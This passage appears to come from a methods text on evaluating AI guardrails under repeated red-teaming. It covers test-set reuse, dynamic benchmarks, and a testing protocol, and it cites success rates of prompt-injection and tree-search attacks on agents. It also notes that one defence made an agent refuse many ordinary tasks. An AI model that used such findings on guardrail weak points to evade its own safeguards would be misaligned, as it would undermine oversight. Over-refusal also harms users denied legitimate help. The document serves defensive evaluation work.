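Even a random sample of attacks will make a defense look stronger than it is if the defender keeps using that sample to choose patches. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate patches on the same 100 saved attacks, without training any of them on those attacks, and ships the one with the lowest attack success rate. If every patch really lets through 20% of attacks, and the results vary independently, the winner will score about 11% on average. On new attacks, it will still let through about 20%.

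The problem gets worse if the company uses each score to design its next candidate. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes a known result for tests with two possible answers. After k tests on the same n cases, a developer who exploits the scores as cleverly as possible can make the error in the measured rate grow as √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy in *The Ladder* (2015), which gives developers less information. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the procedure in three steps:

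1. Start with a recorded error rate of 1.
2. If a new version beats the recorded rate by more than a set margin, record and announce the new rate.
3. Otherwise, announce the old rate again.

The error in the best recorded score is then at most of order (log k)^(2/3)/n^(1/3). Increasing k from 100 tests to 10,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.6 and √(k/n) by 10. A red team can't work this way in general, because the defender needs the details of an attack to fix it. But it can keep a second set of attacks whose details it never shares, and announce only clear improvements on that set.

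Reusing test sets did surprisingly little damage in older research on image recognition. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but those that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, so overfitting from reuse was limited or absent.

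That is less reassuring for red teaming than it sounds, because a defender often trains directly on the attacks that the red team reports, whereas the developers of those image models, by convention, did not train on the test images. After that training, a low success rate on the reported attacks shows only that the training worked on those examples. The final SEAS attacker succeeded 74% of the time against a defender that let through only 7% of a fixed test, and the 74% is probably a better guide to the risk.

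### When more rounds stop helping

One response is to collect new failures in every round and add them to the training data. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform for doing this with human contributors, in the hope that models would improve faster than they did on fixed benchmarks. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far such a process can go. In their model, each round has three steps:

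1. Developers train a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data.
2. People find all the cases that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The organisers add those errors to the data, giving the original data and each round's errors equal weight.

The final system takes a majority vote among the classifiers from all the rounds. After three rounds, its error is of order ε². The reason is that a vote of three fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong together:

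- The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of cases. Those errors make up half of the second round's data, so the second classifier can be wrong on at most 2ε of them. The two are wrong together on at most 2ε² of cases.
- The first classifier's errors make up a third of the third round's data, so the first and third classifiers are wrong together on at most 3ε².
- The second classifier is wrong on at most 2ε of all cases, and the third on at most 3ε of those, which gives 6ε².

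The total is at most 11ε². If each classifier is wrong on up to 1% of its data, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of cases.

More rounds may not improve on this. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data and the votes, the error can remain as high as ε²/8. This happens because each round's errors become a smaller share of the data as rounds are added. With ε at 5% and equal weights, the errors from one round make up only 5% of the data after about 20 rounds, so a new classifier could get all of them wrong and still meet its target.

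Disagreement about the correct answer makes the problem worse. If the share of cases with essentially random labels exceeds ε, those cases can come to dominate the data, because no classifier can get them right. For a guardrail, these would be borderline requests that reviewers label inconsistently. The red team would keep finding "failures" among them, and the company would devote more and more of its training to them.

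A more elaborate design from Shirali and colleagues runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier votes, and then takes a vote among the three resulting votes. This reduces the error further, to order ε³, but takes nine rounds of human work. In simulations of the simple design on two older datasets, one of images and one of text, the error leveled off above zero, although zero error was attainable.

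The theory fits a guardrail classifier better than a whole AI system. It assumes a fixed population of cases and annotators who find every error, but attackers invent new cases and no red team can find every error. Its guarantee applies to the vote, whereas companies usually deploy only the latest classifier. Still, it gives a reason to expect large early gains and then a plateau, which is roughly what happened in *FORK*. A company on a plateau should change how it combines old and new data, or look for a different kind of defence, before paying for more rounds of the same process.

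### A protocol for repeated testing

The following protocol combines these remedies. Each part removes one ambiguity from the success rate.

| Part | Question it settles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen versions of both sides | Did the attacker change, or the defender? | Storing and running old systems |
| Fixed attacker budgets | Did the attack improve, or did the attacker just try more often? | Missing attacks that need longer |
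| Success-versus-budget curves | Does the defence stop attackers or only delay them? | Many attempts on each test case |
| Withheld attack families | Did the defender learn a general protection or only the reported attacks? | Slower fixes for whatever the team withholds |
| Fresh outside team | Is the system stronger, or has the usual team run out of ideas? | Fees, access and uneven skill |
| Retests of old attacks | Do earlier fixes still work? | Several runs of every attack |
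| Harmless requests | Does the system resist attacks or refuse too much? | Collecting and judging borderline cases |

A frozen defender should include the filters, instructions and tool permissions as well as the model, and a frozen attacker should include its attack library and selection rule. For a human team, the company can save only the attacks, so the human rows of the matrix will show how replayed attacks perform, not how the team would adapt.

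Budgets should specify access and time as well as the number of queries. Fifty queries from an expert may take a day, while an automated search can make 800 overnight. Uneven effort can also distort results in open competitions. In the one run by Nasr and colleagues, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the PromptGuard detector in place, compared with 9.3% without it. Different people probably attempted the two challenges, or tried harder at one of them, since the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

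A curve of attack success against attacker effort is more informative than a success rate at one budget. For example, a patch might cut success within ten queries from 50% to 5% but leave success within 800 queries at 70%. Such a patch would stop most casual attackers but only delay determined ones. Wallace and colleagues plot GPT-Red's success against its number of queries, and Clymer and colleagues propose plotting harmful requests fulfilled against hours of work for each human red-teamer.

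A team can't calculate the curve from the success rate per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios in the competition, about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have beaten it in about 80% of the scenarios. They beat it in 35%, so the successes must have clustered in the easier scenarios.

The Gemini tests show the value of withholding some test cases from the defender's training. Tree search succeeded almost every time against Gemini 2.0 with both the email and calendar tools. Against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 53.6% of the time with the email tool, which the training had covered, and 94.6% with the calendar tool, which it had not. Without the calendar tests, DeepMind might have thought the protection was more general than it was. Withholding a whole attack family from the defender leaves a known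 flaw open, which is irresponsible if the flaw is serious. In that case, the team can report the flaw at once and withhold only some of the working variants. Either way, a withheld set is no longer a fair test once the defender has trained on it.

The better a fresh team is, the more informative its failure to break the system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. If a team would report a break in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing is nine times as likely when the system is safe. If it would instead report a break in 85% of safe systems, perhaps because its judge is too lenient, the ratio falls to 1.5. A company can get some idea of how often the team would report a break in an unsafe system by giving it an older version with known flaws alongside the new one, without saying which is which. Dziemian and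 colleagues similarly hid the models' names from participants. If the team can't break the old version either, its failure on the new one means very little.

Retests need a separate category for attempts that the judge couldn't score. *Agentic Security* (2026) found that testing tools routinely record errors, blocked responses and partial compliance as failed attacks. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed and another 20 produce no usable result, the tool will report 20%, although the true rate could be as high as 40%. The paper argues that the attack was working in a disproportionate share of the unscored attempts, so the error makes the system look safer than it is.

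The harmless requests should include borderline ones that resemble attacks. PIGuard reduced the search's success against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A team that measured only attacks would have called that an improvement. If the system refuses none of 300 harmless requests, the true refusal rate is probably below 1%. That is precise enough to catch a patch that causes serious damage, but not one that affects one user in a thousand.

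Few teams could do all of this for every patch. A team can run retests and harmless requests automatically before each release, and continue a small random sample every week. It can add a row and a column to the matrix after each major release, when both sides are likely to have changed most. The outside team is the most expensive part. The two competitions had prize pools of $20,000 and $40,000, so a company might hire an outside team only before a major release or when its own team's success rate has fallen close to zero.
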